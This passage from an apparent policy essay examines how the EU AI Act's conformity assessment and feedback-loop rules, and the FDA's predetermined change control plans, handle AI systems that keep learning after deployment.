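According to the Initiative, current rules, including the AI Act, assume a line between development and deployment. This is only partly true of the Act. Its definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment, and it has special provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and recruitment. A general chatbot mostly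 falls under separate rules for general-purpose models, so the provisions on continued learning would affect a recruitment tool built on a language model more than the language model.

A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

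Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes.

This exception reflects the continuity view, since it treats learning as a series of planned updates that one assessment can cover. Supporters of the novelty view could also welcome its limit to planned changes. Nobody can determine in advance what an unbounded learner will become, so it would need a new assessment once unplanned changes affected its compliance.

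Much depends on how precisely a provider must describe the changes. The wording covers changes to performance as well as to the system, which suggests that describing the training procedure is not enough. Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool states that it wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants and that learning may raise this to at most 12%. If the rate rises by 0.1 points per update, it reaches that limit after 20 updates. A test on 240 suitable applicants has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so it couldn't reliably distinguish 10% from 12%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 applicants. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no independent body would judge its plan.

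The European Commission's *Article 15* is closer to the novelty view because it places a duty specifically on providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn. They must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. The Act therefore covers the problem studied in performative prediction, that a learning system can shape its own data. The article also requires every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but this requirement is neutral between the two views because it concerns results, not how the system changes.

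These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43, but the assessments under that article check compliance with the postponed requirements, so it will have little practical effect until they apply.

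Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union's explanation of this exemption does not mention systems that learn. If a change in weights does not count as a change in design, a system released in 2027 could learn from its users for years without an assessment.

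### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

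The guidance calls for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For instance, the maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify where the images will come from, how the retraining will work, and what accuracy the new version must reach before hospitals receive it. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to turn the stroke detector into a tool for diagnosing tumours.

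This approach applies the continuity view to regulation by dividing learning into modifications that each have a defined purpose and a test. Updates can still be frequent, because the guidance allows a plan to include automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals. But the manufacturer has to specify the changes in advance, which is far easier for a stroke detector than for an assistant that might learn anything its users teach it.

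To account for accumulated changes, the guidance also recommends that manufacturers compare the device after each modification with the unmodified version, explain how one modification affects another, and describe the combined effect of all of them. A manufacturer that followed this advice would avoid comparing each version only with its predecessor. It would also have to consider whether the order of the modifications matters, as the order of tasks did for refusals.
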